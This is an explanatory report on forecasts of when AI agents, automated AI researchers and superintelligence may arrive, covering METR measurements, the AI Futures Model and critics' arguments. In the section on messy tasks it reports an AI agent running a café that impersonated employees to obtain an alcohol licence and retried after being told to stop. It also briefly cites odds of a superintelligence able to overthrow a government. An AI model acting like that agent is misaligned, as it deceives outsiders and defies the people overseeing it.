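# When AI agents and AI innovators will arrive, and which industries and economic institutions should prepare first

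## What the forecasts are about: agents, innovators and automated researchers

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a programmer's command line. An AI innovator is a system that produces new knowledge or inventions, which may include better AI. Forecasts of when each will arrive matter well outside the AI industry, because a power line or a new unemployment insurance scheme takes years to plan, and the people responsible may have to start before the systems they are preparing for exist. The published dates differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving and partly because they use the same name for different things.

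### OpenAI's five levels

The use of "agents" and "innovators" as stages of progress comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI showed its employees a scale of five levels on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* passed on the short definitions from the document that Bloomberg had obtained. In paraphrase they run:

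1. Chatbots, which hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can help with invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization

OpenAI announced a scale to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, a definition repeated in Goldman (2024), *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company's systems were at level 1 of the scale and close to level 2.

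"Agent" and "innovator" are defined too loosely to forecast when either will arrive. Under the short definition of level 3, a program that books a restaurant table is an agent, since booking is an action. In the fuller account that PYMNTS gave, a level-3 system can spend several days acting on a user's behalf, which is much harder to build. Even "several days" is ambiguous, since it could mean the machine's running time or the time a person would have needed for the same work. Level 4 is also ambiguous. If it only requires helping with invention, innovators arrived long ago, because simulation software already does this for chemists. Another wording requires AI that develops innovations itself, which is a much higher bar.

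Another problem with the numbering is that it implies agents come before innovators. A system might find a new proof in a single session and still be unable to complete a week-long task. Axios suspected the AI companies of "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another".

### Milestones with a test attached

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has largely dropped the term AGI and instead forecasts when AI will reach narrower milestones. The plain definitions of these milestones below come from its 2025 and 2026 posts, and the precise ones come from the notes to its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In each precise definition, the group imagines placing the AI in the world as it was at the time of writing.

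| Milestone | In plain words | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would prefer the AI alone to a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI | With 1% of the computing power, the AI has research taste equal to that of a staff whose every member is as skilled as the best one; it also qualifies as an Automated Coder |
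| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | The AI matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all of them at once |

Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. It separates the first two milestones, since an Automated Coder can implement any experiment somebody has thought of, while a Superhuman AI Researcher can also decide which experiments are worth the computing power. Forecasters watch the step from the first to the second closely because it could start recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. The group places artificial superintelligence above all three milestones. Such an AI would exceed the best human by twice the gap between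 the best human and the median professional.

The first two tests compare AI working without people to people working without AI, so AI could pass either one while people are still useful. A company with an Automated Coder might keep all its engineers, because they and the AI together would still do more than the AI alone. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell when the milestone has passed, as no company is likely to dismiss its engineers just to run this test.

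In *Six milestones for AI automation*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) warned that, for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition of a milestone can easily double or triple the median forecast. For example, Cotra defined AI research as fully automated if firing the leading AI company's entire technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) by less than 25%. Cotra admitted that the 25% was arbitrary. Other thresholds on the same scale give quite different milestones.

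The lowest is adequacy, when machines can make any progress without people. No major sector of the economy has ever reached it. If every human left the farms, the combine harvesters would stop and output would fall by 100%, however much the machines add while people are there to run them. Parity comes when removing the AI would slow a sector more than removing the humans would. An Automated Coder, as defined above, is parity for coding. Supremacy comes when removing the humans would raise output for the same resources, as already happens in chess, where a human partner only slows the computer down. Full automation with the 25% threshold lies somewhat beyond parity.

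In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research might be very close to adequacy and expected it within a couple of years, with parity perhaps a couple of years after that. If one forecaster gives a date for adequacy and another gives a date for parity, the second date could therefore be twice as far away even if they agree completely about the technology. Wording seems to affect longer-range forecasts even more. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median dates were 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap looks more like an effect of how the questions were worded than a considered view about technology.

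### Two yardsticks: the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and tested AI models on the same set. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If the horizon is five hours, the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, at more of the shorter ones and at fewer of the longer ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. Both horizons refer to the time a person would need, although many readers take them for the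 time an AI can work unattended. When AI models solve a task, they usually do so much faster than people, as one of the paper's main authors explained in a January note for METR (2026). A long time horizon therefore does not establish that a system can act for a user for several days, and an agent that has run for a week may have done very little.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. It combines many because any single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI infers how hard each benchmark is from models that have taken several, and a model scores higher for doing well on the harder ones. The scale has no natural unit and no maximum. Epoch AI fixed it by giving the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.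 A gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a steeper slope over time means faster progress. When the index was new, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to popular benchmarks, and a model that is excellent in one specialty may score low.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years, but headlines usually report only one. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The mode is the most likely single year. The two can be far apart when a forecast has a long right tail, meaning that it leaves a real chance of arrival several decades late. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had such a tail, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a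 90% chance only by 2085. For an institution that needs five years to prepare, the 10% date may matter most, although people usually quote the median.

Newspapers have already misled readers by confusing the mode of a forecast with other summary figures. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how superhuman AI could emerge in 2027. The group later added a note that 2027 had been their mode, or most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. When they published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, compared the old mode with the date the new model produced when every input was set to its median. The Washington Post compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares the old and new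 medians instead. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, so his timeline did lengthen, but by about a year less than a reader would calculate by counting from 2027. The date a model produces from median inputs can also differ significantly from the median of its full set of simulations.

Forecasts also depend on assumptions about whether anyone will deliberately slow AI development. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its future dates would assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The group had previously been unclear about this, and some of its members had explicitly assumed the opposite of what its supporting documents implied. The newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies agreed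 on a long pause, the milestones would arrive later, but this would not make the forecast wrong. Readers who want to know when to expect the milestones therefore have to account for the chance of such a pause, which makes the expected dates later by an amount the forecast does not include.

### What agents can do in December 2026

Agents have arrived by the looser definitions. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some tests have also become too limited to measure the best models. METR came to label time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks could not measure them properly, and in November it published results from a new set with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues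 (2026) presented those results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Progress is most visible on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the answer. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better at such tasks than Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model. METR based this judgment mainly on Mythos 5.2's strong performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly. It still thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

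Models do less well at work that depends on judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real office tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the ECI.

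Forecasters infer different dates from this record. Some, including the AI Futures Project, expect automated AI researchers in 2027 or 2028. Others expect a longer wait because they think the remaining weaknesses will take time to fix or that something other than research talent will limit progress. A third group distrusts arguments from recent trends and starts from base rates, meaning how often comparable events have happened. A fourth group focuses on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households. They think the date of a capability matters less than the years firms then take to adopt it, so industries should time their preparations by adoption.

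## The case that automated AI researchers arrive in 2027 or 2028

The forecasters with the earliest dates believe that AI is already speeding up AI research, and that the better AI this produces will speed it up further. The AI Futures Project has worked out the argument in the most detail, and Ajeya Cotra has reached similar conclusions by a simpler calculation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a more cautious supporter, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). All of them were responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

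### How AI could speed up its own development

AI researchers work in a cycle. They think of a change that might improve a model, write the code to try it, run the experiment and use the result to decide what to try next. AI takes over the coding first. Each experiment then takes less of the researchers' time, so their company can run more experiments.

Faster coding only helps up to a point, because every experiment also needs computing power. Once AI writes code almost instantly, the company is limited by chips rather than engineers, and it gains more from choosing better experiments than from coding them faster. This is why research taste matters so much to these forecasters. An AI with good taste would learn more from the same chips, and an AI with better taste than any human could run the whole research cycle. It would then help build a successor that was even better at both coding and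 choosing experiments.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, split this loop into three links. A higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a company more research labour, because a better AI does more of the work. More labour adds to the total research effort, but by less if computing power for experiments is scarce. More effort then raises the ECI score again, but by less if researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Progress keeps accelerating without extra chips only if the three links together are strong enough. Otherwise, automated research would still be much faster than today's, but it would not keep getting faster.

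### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project uses a simulation called the AI Futures Model to estimate dates from this argument. The model tracks how effective compute grows and how much AI speeds up that growth. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new training method produces an equally good AI with half the computing power, effective compute doubles.

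The AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three stages, the first of which ends with the Automated Coder. In the December 2025 version, the group extended METR's time-horizon trend to the task length at which it judged that AI could replace a company's coders. It then adjusted the trend for several factors the trend leaves out. Shortages of chips, money, energy or staff could slow it, and AI's help with research could speed it up. The trend might also be steeper than exponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The group reasons that an AI that beats people at tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

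In December 2025, switching from the steeper curve to a plain exponential delayed Kokotajlo's forecast date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed that the horizon would keep doubling every four months, as it recently had, the date was 2030.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. It is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI already has good research taste when coding is fully automated, and if that taste improves rapidly as effective compute grows. A shortage of compute for experiments lengthens this stage because it limits how much automated coding can speed up research.

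In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the outcome depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, which was roughly the assumption behind *AI 2027*, the infinite series of doublings takes 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months in total. Research would become enormously fast within that time, unless it hit some limit first. If each doubling takes 1.2 times as long instead, the doublings take 6, 7.2, 8.6 months and so on, and the explosion fades.

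In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before if only research taste was improving. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got shorter. Growing supplies of computing power add to progress in either case, so the simulated outcomes ranged from superintelligence within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher to a long wait for more chips.

The group runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a spread of dates. Data support only some of these values, and the group acknowledges that the rest are guesses. Its members then use their judgement to adjust the results before publishing their own forecasts.

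### From *AI 2027* to August 2026

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 is the best-known forecast of this kind. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025, the public sees clumsy personal assistants that can order a burrito, while more specialized coding and research agents are starting to change their professions out of public view. The story has two endings, one in which the companies slow down and one in which they race.

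The forecast behind the story used a demanding milestone, the superhuman coder, which is an AI that could match a company's whole coding staff if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. With every input at its median, one version of the model put this milestone in January 2027 if the time horizon grew faster than exponentially and in September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The forecasters have since moved their own median dates both earlier and later.

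| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecast moved to later dates in December 2025 mostly because of corrections to the model, and less because AI progress was disappointing. With median inputs, the date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had in effect assumed that permanently doubling research effort would permanently double the growth of software efficiency, although discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. It also had a bug that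 exaggerated how much early AI systems helped. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year. Counting experiment compute as a separate input added about another year, as did new estimates of other inputs, mostly related to the time horizon.

By April 2026 coding agents had improved faster than the AI Futures Project expected. It had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his bar for an Automated Coder from 80% reliability on tasks that would take a human three years to 80% on tasks that would take one year. Both forecasters moved their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier.

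In August 2026 the group changed its main method because nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mainly extrapolates coding uplift instead, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028.

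Kokotajlo's own median was earlier, at November 2027. Unlike the simple calculation, the full model lets the doublings get shorter as AI takes over more of the work. He got similar dates from forecasts based on the time horizon and on AI companies' revenue, which the group found mildly encouraging. Its members still disagreed widely. Halstead's median was January 2029, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. The group also corrected the model to include the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

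### The update of 10 November 2026

Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues revised their dates again. All of them now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, whereas in August even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. They also called for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier AI development, because they thought companies were not on track to align such a researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals the companies intend.

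The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, a level that companies in the *AI 2027* story reach five months later. In Kokotajlo's August version of their model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance, and the other versions were less aggressive still. The group looked for the fault in its model but reached no firm conclusion, and it warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors.

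It therefore compared the model with several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs |
| Extend researchers' own reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
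| Extend the growth in how much uplift each extra ECI point brings | December 2027 if researchers' reports are accurate; July 2027 if the whole speed-up came in the past 12 months |
| A toy model by Davidson | Some time in 2027, if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

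The research-taste and automation extrapolations and the mid-2028 date all leave out any further speed-up from AI, so they could be too late. The mid-2028 date could also be too early, because it relies on what researchers say about their own productivity, which may be too optimistic. Most of the methods draw on the same recent period at one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

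The table's date of February 2027 comes from discarding most of the model's simulations. The group kept only those in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median of these, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, whereas with Kokotajlo's inputs of December 2025 the model did not reach that level until May 2030. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the simulations that still fitted had slower growth. The group itself forecasts only that the Superhuman AI Researcher is likely at some point in 2027, which is less precise than the filtered model's median.

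### Why a doubling of progress implies a much larger labour uplift

When a company makes progress 1.7 or 2 times as fast, its researchers' productivity must have increased by a much larger factor, for reasons Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The calculation starts from effective compute, the product of training compute and software efficiency. If training compute grows at an exponential rate c and software efficiency at a rate s, effective compute grows at c + s. Suppose AI progress doubles in speed while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. The new rate of software progress, s′, must then make up the whole difference:

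c + s′ = 2(c + s), so s′/s = 2 + c/s

If training compute used to grow half as fast as software efficiency, software must now improve 2.5 times as fast as before. If the two used to grow equally fast, it must improve 3 times as fast. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The lower part of that range fits the AI Futures Project's figure, because replacing the 2 in the equation with 1.7 gives software progress 2.05 to 2.4 times the old rate.

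The next step is from software progress to labour. Researchers cannot improve software by thinking alone, since they also have to test their ideas on computers. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, and assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important:

pace of software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If AI adds labour but no experiment compute, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

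This range covers only the uplift needed to start working at the new speed. Sustaining that speed takes more, because researchers who make discoveries faster also use up the easy ones faster. Before AI helped much, companies offset the growing difficulty by hiring more people and buying more computing power. Now the difficulty grows faster while the human staff grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift must be about 10, but warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models.

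Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Adding nine colleagues would rarely get as much done, because people working together have to divide the work and wait for each other. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

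Anthropic has come close to saying that AI is having this effect. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. In its filing to go public, the company said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic already has.

### Why Mowshowitz is less certain about 2027

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), found METR's result unsurprising. In his view, people at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating, and forecasters who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier. Some well-informed people had expected much less, including the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

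Mowshowitz also explained that the acceleration was hard to see from outside because the scores of Anthropic's public models could fit a steady trend with one jump, at the release of its Mythos model. When METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, the scores no longer fit that pattern, and the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. These figures cover acceleration from every cause, so the 1.7 here is a different measure from the AI Futures Project's 1.7. He also cited Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

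Even so, Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. When growth compounds, a small error in the estimated acceleration can move the final date a long way. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed development. He advised making plans that work whether the critical period comes in 2027 or later.

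### What has to be true for these dates to hold

The forecasts depend on several premises, which critics dispute to different degrees:

- METR's estimate has to be roughly right. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
- AI has to keep improving at the parts of research that it does not yet do well, including the choice of experiments, until it matches the best human researchers.
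- Experiment compute must not cap the speed-up too soon. Davidson points out that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. It does not rule out a cap at several times today's pace.
- For progress to keep accelerating after AI takes over the research, AI has to get better at research faster than discoveries get harder.
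- A Superhuman AI Researcher must be able to reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI through more AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, identified this as a key assumption of the AI Futures Model. It would fail if AI first needed data from other fields that nobody could collect quickly.
- Money and chips have to keep flowing, and neither governments nor companies can deliberately slow development.

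The forecast date for the Superhuman AI Researcher depends on fewer of these premises than the date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. AI could take over AI research in 2027 without setting off an intelligence explosion, or it could remain mediocre at law and medicine for years afterward. Top-Expert-Dominating AI could arrive before 2028 only if neither problem caused much delay.

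## The case for a longer wait

Most serious critics of the 2027 dates accept that AI is improving fast. The writer Dan Williams calls their position "responsible AI scepticism". In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) says they expect AI to speed up its own development less than the AI Futures Project predicts, and to remain uneven for longer. He says they do not think human abilities are beyond machines or that AI is about to stop improving. Williams is sympathetic but concedes that none of their arguments is decisive.

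The critics' own dates have been getting earlier. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said in July 2026 that fully automated AI research was plausible by 2028, though in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* he still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting into the mid-2030s. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Even the 2047 median in the survey of AI academics was 13 years earlier than the previous survey's, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that different definitions explain only part of the disagreement about dates, because people with similar training often disagree about the same data.

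### Expertise outside AI research

The AI Futures Model assumes that more AI research will turn a Superhuman AI Researcher into Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which has to master other fields too. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long wait usually reject this step, because they think the necessary data can't be gathered faster than events happen in the outside world. An automated researcher could test a new training method overnight in its own data centre, but it couldn't learn there which symptoms worry an experienced nurse, because nurses have never written much of that knowledge down.

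If this is right, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled is weak evidence of when AI will master law or medicine. Tadepalli finds the obstacle plausible but has not studied it enough to take a side. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to the 2027 forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI than it is evidence for a ten-year gap.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that advances in AI tend to spread from one field to others. His example in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers invented for translation and later used to generate images. He also describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, of what improved pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) between 2019 and 2026. They found that better data contributed more than better model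 designs. The data improved mainly because AI researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, neither of which requires expertise in another field.

The study is less informative about later stages of training, in which companies do pay for material from particular professions. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a supply chain of firms that build practice environments, for example to teach AI models to write financial models in Excel.

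Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to remove the need for so much data. In a November discussion with Erdil, published as Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he predicted that AI's inefficiency at learning from data would "melt away" as progress accelerated. People become experts with the experience of a single career. If AI learned as efficiently, it would need only a modest amount of data for each profession, and thousands of copies could collect it at the same time.

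AI could also become extremely powerful without closing the gap. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that humans would have little chance of competing with some systems trained entirely inside a data centre. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development. Such a system would not need a nurse's experience. Even if the critics are right that AI will take over medicine slowly, governments may have less time to prepare than the critics think.

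The argument would fail if AI reached expert level in fields such as nursing soon after it took over AI research, even though its developers had collected little new data from those fields. Nobody can test this until AI research is automated. The year's most famous success, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician found with Claude, is little evidence either way, because a computer can check a proof without data from the outside world.

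### Tasks without a clear test of success

AI companies train models on mathematics and coding by letting them attempt a problem many times. A program checks each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This method works much less well for teaching a model to manage a company. The results of a decision may take months to appear, and even then the manager may not know whether another decision would have been better. Wiblin considers this the strongest argument against early dates. Models are clearly worse at such messy tasks, and he thinks they are probably improving at them more slowly too.

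He compared several tests, which the table lists roughly from tidiest to messiest. In the last two, the company Andon Labs has put AI models in charge of real businesses.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Results by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Complete well-defined computer tasks from 44 professions | AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier; its designers think a good human player could make over $60,000 |
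| AA-Briefcase | Do a month of office work from thousands of disorganized files | The best model completed everything in a task about 3% of the time |
| Shop in San Francisco | Manage stock, staff and strategy | Bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |
| Café in Stockholm | Manage staff, suppliers and permits | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |

The café serves coffee, and the AI arranged electricity and broadband. But it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

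The comparison has several weaknesses. Many cafés with human managers also fail, and San Francisco rent accounts for most of the shop's losses. The best strategy in the vending game is strange, and some newer models earned less because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically. More importantly, a low score does not show that improvement is slow, and vending-machine earnings rose tenfold in a year. Wiblin regrets that nobody has a scale for comparing progress on messy tasks with progress on tidy ones, so the claim that AI improves more slowly at messy tasks remains unproven.

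Supporters of early dates reply that AI does not have to be good at running cafés to automate AI research, because much of that research is easy to check. Patel's main example of an easy check is measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and another is measuring how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is finding a measure that AI cannot exploit. In November, models designed useless evaluations for METR, which gives her objection some support.

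A forecaster can be very optimistic about AI coding and still doubt that full automation is close. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years to decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. It put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, almost double the author's previous estimate.

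Wiblin would change his mind if the Andon Labs businesses made a profit in competition with human managers. He thought models had so far improved at messy work from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". Models released since then still fell short in Epoch AI's November test on office work. The evidence for a gap between tidy and messy work has held up over the year, though the gap may be shrinking.

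### Memory and learning on the job

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that people should expect a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. He meant agents that could work like an employee or intern, as Willison (2025) noted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. One reason he gave was that reliability improves slowly. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, he described a "march of nines" in which each step, such as from 90% to 99% reliability or from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. His team at Tesla added two or three nines in five years.

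Long tasks require each step to be very reliable. If an agent must get 20 steps in a row right, and each one succeeds 90% of the time, it finishes only 12% of its tasks. At 99% per step it finishes 82%, and at 99.9% it finishes 98%. A modest improvement in each step can therefore make a useless agent useful quite suddenly.

Something like this happened to coding agents within two months of the interview. Karpathy came to believe they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, according to The Decoder. By March 2026 he had almost stopped writing code by hand, and in May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team. In October he estimated that perhaps 5,000 people in the world had access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). His forecast was far too pessimistic about coding, but it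 may prove more accurate for the agent he originally described, which could do an employee's whole job.

Patel's objection is mainly about learning. In a June 2025 essay, he wrote that large companies were slow to use AI because it was hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of it, not because their managers were too conservative. A new employee becomes more useful over months by learning from mistakes, but a language model usually stops learning when its training ends, and it loses anything it picks up in a session unless it leaves notes for the next one. AI researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

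Patel still thought in August 2026 that notes were inadequate. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagined a line of students who had never played the saxophone. Each plays for a single session and leaves written advice for the next. No student will play well at the first attempt, however long the line, because the skill has to build up in one person's brain. Patel expects the same of many skills that AI would need at work.

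Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel. Others thought the problem was easier or did not matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. A post on the AI blog Interconnects argued that larger systems would eventually behave as if they learned continually without a special method.

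Events have partly supported this last view. Coding agents suddenly became useful without any prior progress on continual learning that Wiblin could find, so they evidently did not need it. It is still unclear whether AI can do whole jobs without continual learning.

Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although he still says that AI is worse than people at almost everything and cannot replace his video editor. He thinks AI can take over AI research first because so much of that research can be checked. Automated researchers would make as much progress in a year as the field made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, producing AI with much more general abilities. He now thinks AI's weak ability to learn on the job delays the automation of most other work, but not of AI research.

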